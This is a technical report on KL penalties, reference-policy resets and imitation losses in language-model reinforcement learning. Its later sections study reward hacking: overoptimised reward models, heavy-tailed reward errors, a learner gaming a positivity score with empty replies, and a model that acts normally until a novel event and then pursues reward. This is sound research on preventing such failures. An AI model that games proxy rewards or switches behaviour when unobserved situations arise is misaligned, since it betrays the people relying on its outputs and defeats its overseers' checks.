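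*Towards a Unified View of Large Language Model Post-Training* (Lv, Zuo and colleagues, 2025) introduced Hybrid Post-Training, which selects the loss separately for each question. The model attempts each question several times, then trains on the reward if it succeeds often enough and on the demonstration if it doesn't. If the optimal policy for the original objective meets this threshold on every question, it remains optimal because no imitation loss applies to it. On a question where even the best policy usually fails, imitation continues indefinitely. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the method scored 7 points higher than the strongest alternative on the 2024 AIME.

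Lv and colleagues also argue that imitation and reward don't conflict, because both are parts of one objective. But that objective is expected reward minus a weighted forward KL toward the demonstrator, which has the same optimum as a fixed cloning loss. Two terms in the same objective can still favour different policies, as in the three-action example.

Small details of a switching rule can decide whether a learner stays at the optimum. *SuperRL* (2025) trains on reward whenever any attempt earns some, and otherwise imitates. A learner that always picks A would therefore keep training on reward. One variant uses reward only if an attempt beats a learned baseline. Once the learner always picks A and the baseline has correctly reached 1, no attempt can beat it, so the variant switches back to imitation, which pulls the learner away from the optimum.

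*Policy and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents* (2026) uses a continuous rule for a different added loss, which trains the model to predict what it will observe next. The weight is

$$\lambda=\max\Big(0,\;1-\frac{\bar R}{R_{\max}}\Big)$$

where R̄ is the average return over a group of attempts and R_max is the highest possible return. The same rule would work well for a cloning loss in the three-action example. By the earlier limit for cloning losses, the optimum for a given λ loses at most 0.95λ in reward. Setting the next λ equal to the lost reward therefore shrinks it by at least 5 per cent each time, and it approaches zero. But the designer has to know the highest achievable return. If they set R_max to 1.2 when the best policy can earn only 1, the weight never falls below 0.17.

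Other methods learn how to balance the two losses. *AMFT* (2025) combines them using a weight between 0 and 1 that it adjusts throughout training, and it interprets imitation as a second reward. Under that interpretation, the original optimum is guaranteed to be preserved only if the learned weight on imitation reaches zero. *GAC* (2026) adjusts the mixture according to how noisy the two training signals are. Its experiments cover only tasks where fixed rules can check the answers, so they don't show how it would behave with a learned reward.

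The method most similar to TGRL is BRIDGE, from *Beyond Two-Stage Training*. It compares the reward of a model trained on both the cloning and reinforcement-learning losses with that of a copy trained on reward alone. A small set of additional parameters is trained using this comparison to make the demonstrations more useful for earning reward. In a preliminary experiment, training on a fixed, equal mixture of the two losses earned less reward than reinforcement learning alone. BRIDGE improved average accuracy on five mathematics tests by more than three points over the other methods, reaching 49.9 per cent with Qwen3-8B-Base. Unlike TGRL, it keeps the weights on the main model's two losses fixed, so the cloning loss's share of the update isn't reduced when the main model does worse than the reward-only copy.

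## Language-model fine-tuning with a fixed, removed or reset reference

A designer who fine-tunes a language model with a KL penalty can change the reference policy as well as the penalty's weight, β. Current methods keep the reference fixed, remove it, or periodically reset it to a recent copy of the learner. A fixed reference shifts the optimum as long as β is positive, and removing the reference immediately restores the original objective. Resets bring the optimum closer to the original problem's solution even if β never changes. The choice also affects whether training reaches the optimum, because a learner can stop producing good responses that its starting model produced.

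### How the penalty entered language-model training

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, to continue passages in a positive or vividly descriptive style and to summarise articles. People picked the best of four texts, and a second network, the reward model, learned to predict their choices. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to maximise the predicted score minus a KL penalty for diverging from the language model as it was before reinforcement learning. For the style tasks, that model had already been fine-tuned on books with supervised learning.

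The researchers used the penalty to encourage variety, as an entropy bonus does, and to keep the learner close to the kind of text on which the reward model was valid. In the style tasks, people judged only style, so the researchers also relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic, and called it "an important part of the task definition". The first purpose is that of a hint, but the last makes the penalty part of the objective.

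Runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different divergences from the reference, which made them hard to compare. For some experiments, the researchers instead chose a target divergence and let a controller adjust β:

$$e_t=\mathrm{clip}\Big(\frac{\mathrm{KL}_t-\mathrm{KL}_{\mathrm{target}}}{\mathrm{KL}_{\mathrm{target}}},\,-0.2,\,0.2\Big),\qquad \beta_{t+1}=\beta_t\,(1+0.1\,e_t)$$

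The weight β rises when the learner's distance from the reference is above the target and falls when it is below. Each update changes β by at most 2 per cent, so doubling it takes at least about 35 updates.

The target then determines the optimum, as a cap on divergence does. If the policy cannot reach the target, as with 3.5 nats in the three-action example, the controller keeps lowering β, eventually by about 1.4 per cent per update, and the penalty shrinks towards zero.

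According to the RLHF Book's *Lecture 10*, the training library TRL once included such a controller but later deleted it, and the training codebase open-instruct now uses a constant β of 0.05.

### Fixed references and coverage collapse

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, argue that with a fixed reference, β must be of order ε or smaller for the learner to come within ε of the highest expected reward. For example, suppose the best answer earns 0.02 more than a more common one, which the reference gives 16 times as often. To lose less than 0.01 in expected reward, the learner must pick the better answer more than half the time, which requires β to be below 0.02/ln 16, or about 0.0072.

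The requirement is a worst case, because a larger weight is enough when inferior answers earn much less, as in the three-action example.

Even when β is low enough, training may take extremely long to reach the optimum. Huang and colleagues measure a policy's coverage by the average number of samples it needs to produce an optimal response:

$$C_\pi=\mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{1}{\pi(\mathcal{Y}^*_x\mid x)}\right]$$

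Here 𝒴\*ₓ is the set of optimal responses to prompt x, and a lower number means better coverage. The reference policy in the three-action example picks A one time in 20, so its number is 20.

They then prove that for any permitted error ε up to 1/64, there is a problem with a single prompt on which ordinary policy-gradient training goes badly wrong. The starting model produces an optimal response at least once in six samples. During training, the expected number of samples nevertheless grows to

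$$C_{\pi_t}=\exp\!\big(\Theta(1/\sqrt{\varepsilon})\big)$$

before the learner comes within ε of the optimum for good. The symbol Θ means that the exponent is proportional to 1/√ε, with a constant that the theorem leaves unspecified. If that constant were 1, an ε of 0.01 would correspond to about 22,000 samples and an ε of 0.001 to about 50 trillion. The number of training steps grows at least in proportion to the number of samples.

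Huang and colleagues call this coverage collapse. It occurs with or without a KL penalty toward the starting model, whatever the penalty's weight. The proof uses exact gradients and a separate adjustable score for each response, so the collapse can't be due to sampling noise or shared parameters. Expected reward rises throughout the collapse, so a designer who watches only the reward would see steady progress and then a long plateau.

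A mild version of this occurs in the three-action example, where the first gradient steps favour B over A because B is much more common. With exact gradients and no penalty, the probability of A falls from 5 per cent to about 3 per cent before it recovers. It recovers soon because the starting policy has only one bad action to eliminate and the gap between A and B is fairly large.

The KL penalty opposes the fall, but weakly when β is small. If the optimal response has dropped to a millionth of its reference probability, the penalty raises its effective reward by β times the logarithm of a million, which is only 0.14 at β = 0.01. The policy gradient multiplies that bonus by the response's current probability, so each step restores the response less as it becomes rarer. A larger β would counter the fall sooner, but with a fixed reference it would also keep the optimum of the penalised objective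 too far from the best reward.

The problem lies in the path training takes, not in the optimum. As β falls, the exact solutions of the penalised problem never make an optimal response less likely than under the reference. Sampling from the starting model would also work in Huang and colleagues' construction. If one response in six is optimal, 25 samples include at least one optimal response about 99 per cent of the time.

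The theorem shows that collapse can happen but doesn't establish how often it does. Huang and colleagues conjecture that it will persist in realistic training because their construction is so simple. A language model has many more responses that could displace the best one, but it also shares parameters across prompts, so success on one prompt can help with others.

### Removing the reference

*DAPO* (2025), a training recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, briefly explains why it sets β to zero. Training on human preferences aims to adjust a model's behaviour while keeping it close to the original. A model that learns to reason at length moves far from its starting point anyway, so the restriction isn't necessary. The recipe also checks final answers with a rule instead of a learned reward model, so it has less need for a penalty that keeps the learner close to outputs that a reward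 model can score accurately.

The published results don't isolate the effect of removing the penalty. Ordinary GRPO took Qwen2.5-32B to 30 per cent on the 2024 AIME, and five other changes raised the score to 50. The largest gain, from 42 to 50, came with a rule that discards prompts whose sampled responses are all right or all wrong.

Tests with and without the KL penalty give more direct evidence. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to reproduce DeepSeek's reasoning model, describes two such tests. In Open-Reasoner-Zero, the penalty was unnecessary and significantly restricted the growth of response length. In Skywork-OR1, the penalty quickly drove the divergence from the reference toward zero, and accuracy on the 2024 AIME levelled off. Both teams left the penalty out.

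The survey also lists Dr. GRPO among the methods that omit the penalty. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) introduced this method, whose main change to GRPO is to remove a bias that may lead to longer and longer incorrect responses. Light-R1 and Logic-RL kept the penalty and still reported substantial improvements, so the penalty doesn't always prevent learning.

The accuracy lost to a KL penalty can depend on the size of the model. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5 models on grade-school mathematics with rule-based rewards for correct answers and formatting. The 0.5-billion-parameter model reached 52.1 per cent accuracy without a penalty and 44.2 per cent with a penalty weight of β = 0.05. The 1.5-billion-parameter model reached 72.9 per cent without the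 penalty and 72.4 per cent with it. They did not tune β for this task, so a lower weight might have reduced the smaller model's accuracy less.

Removing the penalty doesn't remove the reference policy's influence, because training still starts from the same model. That model largely determines which prompts contribute to learning. If it solves a prompt once in 1,000 attempts, at least one of the 16 responses DAPO samples for that prompt will be correct only about 1.6 per cent of the time. Otherwise, DAPO discards the prompt.

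The starting model also affects how quickly rare responses can become common. GRPO and the earlier policy-gradient algorithm PPO both use clipping, which removes the incentive to change a token's probability by more than a set proportion on one batch. With the usual limit of 20 per cent, a token with a probability of 0.01 can rise to 0.012, while one with a probability of 0.9 can rise to 1. If the rare token's probability rose by the full 20 per cent on every batch, it would need about 22 batches to reach 0.5. DAPO raises the upper limit to 28 per cent, which would reduce that to 16.

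The starting probabilities also affect which of several equally rewarded answers the learner ends up giving, as in the five-answer example. But the objective has no term that pulls the learner back if it loses a useful response during training.

### What repeated resets do to the optimum

Suppose the learner solves the penalised problem exactly, becomes the new reference, and solves the problem again with the same β. By the tilting formula, each round multiplies every probability by the same exponential factor before rescaling:

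$$\pi_k(a)\;\propto\;\pi_{k-1}(a)\,e^{r(a)/\beta}\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a)\,e^{k\,r(a)/\beta}$$

The right-hand side is the optimum for a single round with weight β/k and the original reference. If each round is solved exactly, resetting the reference therefore has the same effect as annealing the weight, even though the weight stays at β. The table shows five rounds in the three-action example at β = 0.1.

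| Round | Equivalent fixed weight | Probability of A | Divergence from this round's reference | Divergence from the original reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 31.6% | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| 2 | 0.050 | 77.3% | 0.44 | 1.83 |
| 3 | 0.033 | 96.2% | 0.14 | 2.73 |
| 4 | 0.025 | 99.5% | 0.02 | 2.95 |
| 5 | 0.020 | 99.9% | 0.003 | 2.99 |

The learner ends up almost as far from the original reference as a policy that always picks A, though no single round moves it by more than half a nat.

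The β/k result depends on the reverse KL. With GRPO's usual estimate, which acts like a cloning loss for a single decision, solving each round exactly at a weight of 0.1 would give A a probability of 60 per cent after one round, 86 after two and 95 after three. Resets still lead to the original optimum, but the error shrinks by a constant factor instead of following the β/k rule: once A is common, each further round cuts B's share to about a third of its previous value.

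Under the reverse KL, an action with zero probability stays at zero, whether the original reference never takes it or the learner drops it completely in a later round.

Very rare actions can return, but their loss takes more rounds to undo after a reset. Suppose an imperfect round leaves A with a probability of one in a million and B with nearly all the rest. If the designer kept the original reference and used β = 0.02, the optimum would still pick A 99.9 per cent of the time. If the designer instead makes the damaged policy the new reference and keeps β at 0.1, A needs seven exact rounds to overtake B, compared with two when starting from the original reference.

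### A moving reference as a step-size rule

Some methods penalise departures from both a recent policy and a fixed reference. Brown, Wells and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularised Q-Learning*, prove that their algorithm makes the same updates as a method that maximises an objective of this kind. With κ for the weight on the previous policy π_k, and β for the weight on the fixed reference, the objective for a single decision is

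$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[r]-\kappa\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_k)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

Let L_k be the log-odds of A over B under the previous policy and L_ref the log-odds under the fixed reference. Maximising the objective gives

$$L_{k+1}=\frac{\kappa L_k+\beta L_{\mathrm{ref}}+r(A)-r(B)}{\kappa+\beta}$$

Training settles when L stops changing. Setting L_{k+1} equal to L_k cancels κ and leaves

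$$L=L_{\mathrm{ref}}+\frac{r(A)-r(B)}{\beta}$$

This is the usual optimum for a penalty of weight β toward the fixed reference, so κ does not affect where the learner ends up. It affects only how fast the learner gets there, because each round closes a fraction β/(κ + β) of the remaining gap. At β = 0.05, the learner ends up picking A 77 per cent of the time both with κ = 0.1, which closes a third of the gap per round, and with κ = 1, which closes about 5 per cent.

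If β is zero, each round adds (r(A) − r(B))/κ to the log-odds, exactly as resets do. A penalty toward a recent copy of the learner therefore limits how far the policy can move in each round, but not how far it can move in total. By the definitions used earlier, this penalty is closer to a hint than to a permanent part of the objective.

In one set of experiments in *Target Policy Optimization* (2026), the penalty had only this role. The models were trained from scratch, so there was no supervised model to imitate. Instead, GRPO used a penalty of weight 0.04 for moving away from the policy that had generated the current batch, which limited drift over several passes through the same data. When the reward came only at the end of an attempt, removing the penalty made GRPO collapse, and its error rose during training.

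The penalty's effect also depends on the length of a round. Immediately after a reset, the learner and the reference are identical, so the penalty's gradient is zero. A program that reset the reference after every gradient step would therefore train as if it had no penalty, while one that never reset it would have a fixed reference.

### What the theory guarantees

Real training solves each round only approximately, and the errors could build up. Huang and colleagues analyse a general procedure, Approximate Policy Mirror Descent, that resets the reference to the latest policy and then approximately solves the penalised problem. If T rounds are exact, the lost reward is at most

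$$\frac{\beta\log C_{\mathrm{ref}}}{T}$$

where C_ref is the number of samples that the original model needs to produce an optimal response. This limit grows only with the logarithm of C_ref, and more rounds can compensate for a larger β.

They prove almost the same limit for inexact rounds, with 2C_ref inside the logarithm, provided that each new policy's divergence from its exact target is at most

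$$\frac{1}{64\,C_{\mathrm{ref}}\,T^2\log(eT)}$$

Under the same condition, every policy along the way produces optimal responses at least half as often as the original model does on most prompts. With 100 rounds, the theorem guarantees this for at least 79 per cent of prompts. Coverage on those prompts therefore can't collapse as it can with a fixed reference.

The accuracy requirement is strict. With C_ref = 20 and five rounds, each policy must be within about 0.000012 nats of its target. Huang and colleagues note that training programs commonly take only one to four gradient steps in this inner loop, while their theory supports solving each round more thoroughly.

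To show that a program can meet the requirement with a reasonable amount of computation, they study a simplified model in which training adjusts only the weights on frozen features and the reward is a linear function of the same features. In this model, β can stay constant as the permitted error ε shrinks. The number of gradient steps grows roughly as 1/ε³, compared with the exponential growth in their example of coverage collapse.

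That difference matters most at high accuracy. If we set the unspecified constants to 1, ignore logarithms and use the largest learning rate the theorem allows, both formulas give about 10⁶ steps at ε = 0.01. At ε = 0.001, they give about 10⁹ steps with resets and 10¹⁶ without. In a small simulation with exact gradients, resetting the reference every 100 steps avoided the long plateau that slowed learning with a fixed reference.

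These guarantees apply to learners that start with reasonable coverage. If the original model needs 10⁴⁰ samples to produce an optimal response, the guaranteed number of steps is proportional to 10⁴⁰. Huang and colleagues also treat each response as a single unit, and acknowledge that the length and structure of real responses can significantly affect training.

### ProRL and prolonged training

NVIDIA's *Scaling Up RL* (2025) describes ProRL, a method for continuing reinforcement learning well beyond the point where it usually stalls. The researchers started with a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had already learned reasoning from DeepSeek-R1's responses. They trained it on 136,000 problems in mathematics, coding, science, logic puzzles and instruction-following, using about 16,000 GPU hours.

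The researchers kept a KL penalty because they found it stabilised training and preserved variety in the model's responses. They thought the case for removing it applied mainly to models that haven't had supervised fine-tuning, which benefit more from moving away from their starting point. But as training continued, the penalty increasingly dominated the loss and the policy updates shrank. They therefore periodically reset the reference to a recent copy of the learner and reinitialised the optimiser's running averages of past gradients.

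The reference was reset when validation scores fell sharply or stopped improving, not at fixed intervals. At the end of the first run, training became unstable and scores declined. After a reset, a second run with the same set-up continued to improve.

By the end, the model's average single-attempt accuracy had risen by 14.7 per cent on mathematics, 13.9 on coding and 54.8 on logic puzzles. We can't tell how much of this came from resets, because later stages also added instruction-following data, penalised responses that failed to stop, doubled the samples per prompt and lengthened the context window. The second run isolates the reset best, but it also used a fresh optimiser and more training, and no comparison run continued without a reset.

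The resets probably did not help by moving the optimum, because the penalty's weight was 0.0001. If we ignore GRPO's rescaling of rewards, a reward difference of 1 between two responses would outweigh a gap of up to 10,000 nats in their log-probabilities under the reference, which is more than a nat per token for responses of 8,000 tokens.

The penalty could still disrupt training. The recipe uses GRPO's estimate, which contains the ratio of the reference's token probability to the learner's. If the reference gives a token a probability of 0.5 and the learner gives it one in a million, the estimate for that token is about 500,000, and the penalty is about 50 even with a weight of 0.0001. The learner rarely samples such tokens, but they could account for some of the sudden increases in measured KL that the researchers observed. Resetting the reference returns the ratio to 1.

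### Do resets do more than lower the weight?

If each round of training reached its exact optimum, resetting the reference would achieve nothing that a lower penalty weight β couldn't. Ackermann and colleagues tested this by training models to summarise Reddit posts. They used a large reward model as a stand-in for the true reward, and trained the summarisers on scores from a smaller reward model that had learned from the large model's preferences. They tuned β for each method and reset the reference every 200 steps.

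The table shows how often the large reward model preferred a learner's summary to a human-written one.

| Model | Before reinforcement learning | Fixed reference | With resets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 17.8% | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 25.6% | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 16.4% | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 28.1% | 82.5% | 82.0% |

Resets helped three of the four models considerably. For Pythia 1B, no fixed β the researchers tried did as well as resets. They also tried lowering the weight to β/i in round i while keeping the original reference, which should give the same sequence of exact optima as resets. This worked better than a constant weight but not as well as resets.

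Five rounds of exact optimisation at β = 0.3, with the reference reset between rounds, have the same optimum as one round at β = 0.06. As this β/k result predicts, a learner with a weight of 0.3 had roughly the same training reward after five resets as one with a fixed reference and a weight of 0.06. But the learner with resets scored much higher on the large reward model, which stands in for the true reward.

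So resets gave no clear advantage over a lower β on the training reward itself. The gain came from finding policies for which that reward was more accurate. Ackermann and colleagues attribute this to long rounds, which continue after the reward has stopped rising and so reach policies whose reward changes little when the parameters change slightly. The next round's penalty then keeps the learner near those policies, whereas a penalty toward the original reference with a decreasing weight does not.

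Resets didn't have an advantage on every task. On AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions, with GPT-4.1 Nano as the judge, the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model had a win rate of 12.8 per cent with no penalty, 16.9 per cent with a fixed reference and 17.4 per cent with resets. For the 3-billion-parameter model, the rates were 44.2, 52.8 and 49.2 per cent, so a fixed reference did better than resets. These runs lasted at most 1,000 steps, and the researchers stopped some early, so there was less time for resets to accumulate an effect.

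*Efficient Multilingual Reasoning Transfer via Progressive Code-Switching* (2026) trained a model to reason in a new language. The method reset the reference and applied a penalty late in training, when the model had to reason almost entirely in that language. Removing the reset and the penalty together substantially reduced performance, but this doesn't show whether a penalty toward the original reference would have worked as well.

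### Current practice

Published training runs vary widely in the weight and the reference. The table compares five set-ups from work on DAPO, ProRL, summarisation and training from scratch. For the two summarisation set-ups, it gives the range of weights tried.

| Training run | Weight β | Reference policy | When the reference changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO | 0 | None | Not applicable |
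| Nemotron-Research-Reasoning-Qwen-1.5B (ProRL) | 0.0001 | Recent copy of the learner | When validation scores fall or stall |
| Pythia 1B summariser, fixed reference | 0.03 to 0.08 | Supervised model | Never |
| Pythia 1B summariser, with resets | 0.2 to 0.4 | Recent copy of the learner | Every 200 steps |
| GRPO from scratch | 0.04 | Policy that generated the current batch | Every batch |

A penalty weight means little without its reference, so a designer who copies a weight from another project also needs to copy its reset schedule. In the two summarisation set-ups, the weights with resets were several times higher than those with a fixed reference. Yet the exact optimum after ten rounds with a weight of 0.3, resetting the reference each round, is the same as with a weight of 0.03 and a fixed reference.

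Developers of large open models have also made different choices about the KL penalty. Huang and colleagues say that DeepSeek's training combines the penalty with periodic resets and that the Olmo team omits it. Ackermann and colleagues say that the GLM-4.5 team also omits it.

Kimi K1.5 and K2, models from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, use resets without an explicit KL term. As Huang and colleagues describe it, the training program samples responses y to each prompt x from the latest policy π_k and minimises the average of

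$$\Big(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_k(y\mid x)}-\big[r(x,y)-\bar r(x)\big]\Big)^2$$

where r̄(x) is the average reward for the prompt. The loss is smallest when a response's log-probability has risen in proportion to how far its reward exceeds the average, which is approximately the tilting formula with π_k as the reference. The match isn't exact because the average reward differs from the constant that makes the tilted probabilities add up to 1. In the three-action example at β = 0.1, the average is 0.69 and the correct constant is 0.816.

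Huang and colleagues prove that this method also preserves coverage in their simplified model. It needs a higher β than the explicit penalty does to keep the error from the average small, so it needs more resets. The number of gradient steps grows roughly as 1/ε^3.5 instead of 1/ε³.

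## Whether the penalty belongs in the objective when the reward is imperfect

So far this report has judged policies by how much task reward they earn. But designers often choose a task reward because what people want is hard to measure directly. In such cases the task reward is a proxy for the true reward, which is the benefit people actually get from an action. A learner is reward hacking when it earns task reward in ways that don't raise true reward.

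This supports keeping the KL penalty if three premises hold. First, the task reward is only a proxy for what people want. Second, the reference policy, usually trained on human examples, carries information about what they want that the proxy lacks (Korbak and colleagues interpret this policy as a prior). Third, a KL penalty uses that information well. If all three hold, the designer meant to pose the penalised problem, and annealing β to zero discards part of the specification.

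The case against including the penalty in the objective is strongest when a program can reliably check answers. The task reward then matches the true reward, so at the optimum the penalty can only reduce reward.

Both cases can apply within one task. *GARDO* (2025), which deals with reward hacking in image generators, uses the tilting formula to compare pairs of outputs. Optimising the proxy does no harm on pairs it ranks as the true reward does, but it shifts the learner toward the worse output on pairs it ranks the wrong way round. A penalty with a single β resists harmless and harmful shifts alike.

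### A flawed score in the three-action example

Suppose a bug makes the scoring program give C a score of 1.2 instead of 0. A still scores 1 and B still scores 0.8, and the true rewards remain 1, 0.8 and 0. The solution to the original problem is now to pick C every time, which earns a true reward of 0.

The table shows the best policy under a KL penalty for each of two reference policies. The usual reference picks C 15 per cent of the time. The other picks C once in 10,000 attempts, A 5 per cent of the time and B otherwise.

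| Weight β | C common in reference: share of C | True reward | C rare in reference: share of C | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 15% | 0.690 | 0.01% | 0.810 |
| 1 | 20.6% | 0.646 | 0.01% | 0.812 |
| 0.2 | 54.2% | 0.380 | 0.07% | 0.824 |
| 0.1 | 87.5% | 0.108 | 0.4% | 0.852 |
| 0.06 | 98.2% | 0.017 | 3.2% | 0.889 |
| 0.04 | 99.8% | 0.002 | 20.8% | 0.774 |
| 0.02 | over 99.9% | under 0.001 | 97.8% | 0.022 |

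When C is common, training lowers true reward at every β. A strong penalty makes the loss smaller, but not training the reference policy at all would give a higher true reward. The usual reference policy picks C three times as often as A, and the proxy reward also favours C, so no value of β makes the learner pick A more often than C.

When C is rare, the argument for keeping the penalty works. True reward rises to about 0.89 near β = 0.06, and a designer who anneals further loses nearly all of it. But the useful range is narrow, since A is the most common action only when β is between about 0.032 and 0.068. A designer who doesn't know about the bug can't calculate those limits.

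A cloning loss protects much less against a rare exploit than a KL penalty does. With λ = 0.1 and a demonstrator who picks C once in 10,000 attempts, the best policy picks C 74 per cent of the time under a cloning loss and 0.4 per cent under a KL penalty of the same weight. The cloning weight would have to rise to about 0.38 before C became rare. The specification argument therefore mainly supports the KL penalty.

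Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, derive an exact expression for the true reward lost by optimising a proxy under a KL penalty, and conclude that this loss grows exponentially with the error and with 1/β. In the tilting formula, an action whose proxy score is too high by x gains an extra factor of e^(x/β). Here the error on C is 1.2, so the factor is 3.3 at β = 1 and about 163,000 at β = 0.1. When rewards are bounded, the loss itself must level off, because it can't exceed the range of true reward.

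### Overoptimising a reward model

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured a similar rise and fall in language models. Human judgements were too expensive to collect at every stage of training, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They used it to label pairs of responses, then trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on those labels. Finally, they trained a policy on a smaller model's scores and checked the results with the large one.

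The large model's score rose at first and later fell, while the smaller model's score kept rising. Let d be the square root of the policy's KL divergence from its starting point. For reinforcement learning, the following curve fitted the large model's score:

$$R(d)=d\,(a-b\log d)$$

The constants a and b depend on the set-up. The curve peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1), where its derivative is zero. Larger proxy models had a smaller b, so their peaks came later and higher. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same curve fits methods that learn from preference pairs without a separate reward model. The effect of more preference data was less regular, and *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that the 2022 work gave no explicit law for it.

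Most of the runs had no KL penalty. When Gao and colleagues added one and varied its weight, the policy reached a higher proxy score at a given divergence, but its true score, as judged by the large model, was no higher. The true score depended only on how far the policy had diverged, and the penalty made the policy settle at a smaller divergence. They therefore likened the penalty to early stopping, because halting an unpenalised run at the same divergence would give the same true score.

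If that holds generally, the penalty uses little of the information in the reference policy. It limits how far the policy moves but doesn't steer it toward better responses at that distance. The result doesn't justify annealing, however, because a designer who lowers β to zero and keeps training lets the policy move past the peak. To do without the penalty, they need some measure of true reward so they can stop in time.

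Gao and colleagues warned that the finding could be particularly sensitive to training settings. The same KL distance also corresponds to different amounts of optimisation in different methods. Sampling 1,000 responses and keeping the one with the highest proxy score moves the policy only about 6 nats from its starting point, while reinforcement learning has to move it much further for a similar amount of optimisation.

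In a simple model, random error in the proxy would not make the true score fall. If the true reward and the proxy's error are independent and normally distributed, selecting for a high proxy score partly selects for noise but still raises true reward. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to responses unlike those the reward model was trained on. If longer answers were always better in its training data, for example, it may keep rewarding length after extra length stops helping. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) likewise says that hacking worsens as the policy drifts from the reward model's training data. This is the best reason to expect that staying close to the reference policy helps, since that data usually comes from the reference policy or a similar one.

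### Errors with heavy tails

Staying close to the reference policy protects true reward only if a learner can't exploit large reward errors while doing so. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that a learner sometimes can. They write the proxy reward as true reward plus an error, and examine how often extreme errors occur under the reference policy. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding t falls more slowly than any exponential as t grows.

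Suppose the reference policy produces a response with a proxy score above t with probability 1/t³. A learner can raise the total probability of such responses to 10/t and keep the relative probabilities of all other responses the same. This raises the average proxy score by at least about 10. The divergence from the reference policy is 0.15 nats at t = 1,000 and only 0.0003 nats at t = 1,000,000, because the learner then changes its behaviour in only one attempt in 100,000. If the extreme scores come from errors and the true reward has light tails, the average true reward barely changes.

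The learner can make the gain arbitrarily large while making the divergence arbitrarily small. The penalised objective therefore has no maximum at any positive β, however large, and the normalising constant in the tilting formula is infinite. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target.

They also prove a more favourable result for the case where the error and the true reward are independent and light-tailed, and the true reward has no upper limit. The average true reward at the optimum then grows without limit as β goes to zero. This happens because the tilting factor for the proxy is the product of one factor for the true reward and one for the error, and under independence the error factor doesn't affect how the other factor changes the distribution of true reward. A designer in this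 situation should lower β as far as possible.

Neither result supports keeping the penalty as part of the specification. The penalty fails with heavy-tailed errors, and with light-tailed independent errors it only holds the learner back. It can help when the size of the error depends on the true reward, as in the example with the scoring bug. In that case, even errors that average zero at every level of true reward can be harmful. Kwa and colleagues describe a case where only mediocre outputs have errors. Accepting only outputs with very high proxy scores then selects mediocre outputs whose scores are inflated by error, and average true reward is no better than before.

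To see which case applies in practice, they examined two open reward models. Scores for 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model looked approximately normal, which suggests light tails, though scores for random text were more ambiguous. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. Using the best one in 1 per cent of responses would raise the KL divergence by 13.35 nats and the average score by only about 0.02, so it was a poor exploit. However, the search covered a tiny part of the possible sequences, and light tails don't make the errors independent. A score with fixed limits, such as 0 or 1 from a checker, can't have heavy tails.

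### When the reference is unsure about the demonstrator

Designers who want a learner to avoid anything a trusted person would never do usually can't measure how far it diverges from that person, so they penalise its divergence from a model that imitates the person instead. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows how much this substitution can matter.

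In the version of the example where C is rare, suppose the demonstrator would never pick C, and the reference gives it a probability of one in 10,000 only because the records don't rule it out. A learner that always picks C then has a divergence of 9.2 nats from the reference, which is within a budget of 10 nats, but its divergence from the demonstrator is infinite. Training an imitator makes the demonstrator's divergence from the imitator small, but this doesn't limit the learner's divergence from the demonstrator.

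Cohen and colleagues argue that careful imitators are especially vulnerable in new situations. They study an idealised Bayesian imitator that considers every program the demonstrator might be following and gives shorter programs more initial weight. One such program behaves normally until some event that has never happened before, and then pursues the reward. If that rule adds 20 bits to the program, the imitator gives the altered program at least 2⁻²⁰ times the weight of the original. Both programs fit all past observations equally well, so more data from before the event doesn't change this ratio. When the event occurs, a learner can therefore switch to the altered behaviour for a total KL penalty of about 14 nats, however long it continues.

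They tested part of this argument with Mixtral, an open language model. A learner wrote a teacher's side of a conversation, and Mixtral wrote the student's replies. The learner was rewarded for how positive the replies sounded. Its total divergence from Mixtral over a 256-token conversation couldn't exceed a fixed limit.

With 20 nats, the learner used much of its budget early to establish a pattern in which both sides said nothing, because an empty reply counted as neutral and earned 0.5. With 10 nats, it moved toward the same pattern with moderate success. GPT-3.5 judged the original model's conversations better than the learner's in 85 per cent of comparisons at 10 nats and 89 per cent at 20 nats. e¹⁰ is about 22,000, and Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real teaching conversations looks like this. The learner had therefore probably moved further from real teachers than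 from the model that imitates them.

The experiment shows that a small average penalty per token can permit a large change in behaviour, because one early switch can affect everything that follows. It doesn't confirm the whole theory, which concerns near-optimal behaviour and an imitator that no computer could run.

One proposed remedy is a pessimistic imitator. It keeps a set of plausible models of the demonstrator and assigns each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. If the correct model is in the set, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the demonstrator does, so limiting divergence from the imitator also limits divergence from the demonstrator. The probabilities may sum to less than 1, and the imitator asks for help with the remaining probability. No one yet has a practical version, and a strict one would ask for help often at first.

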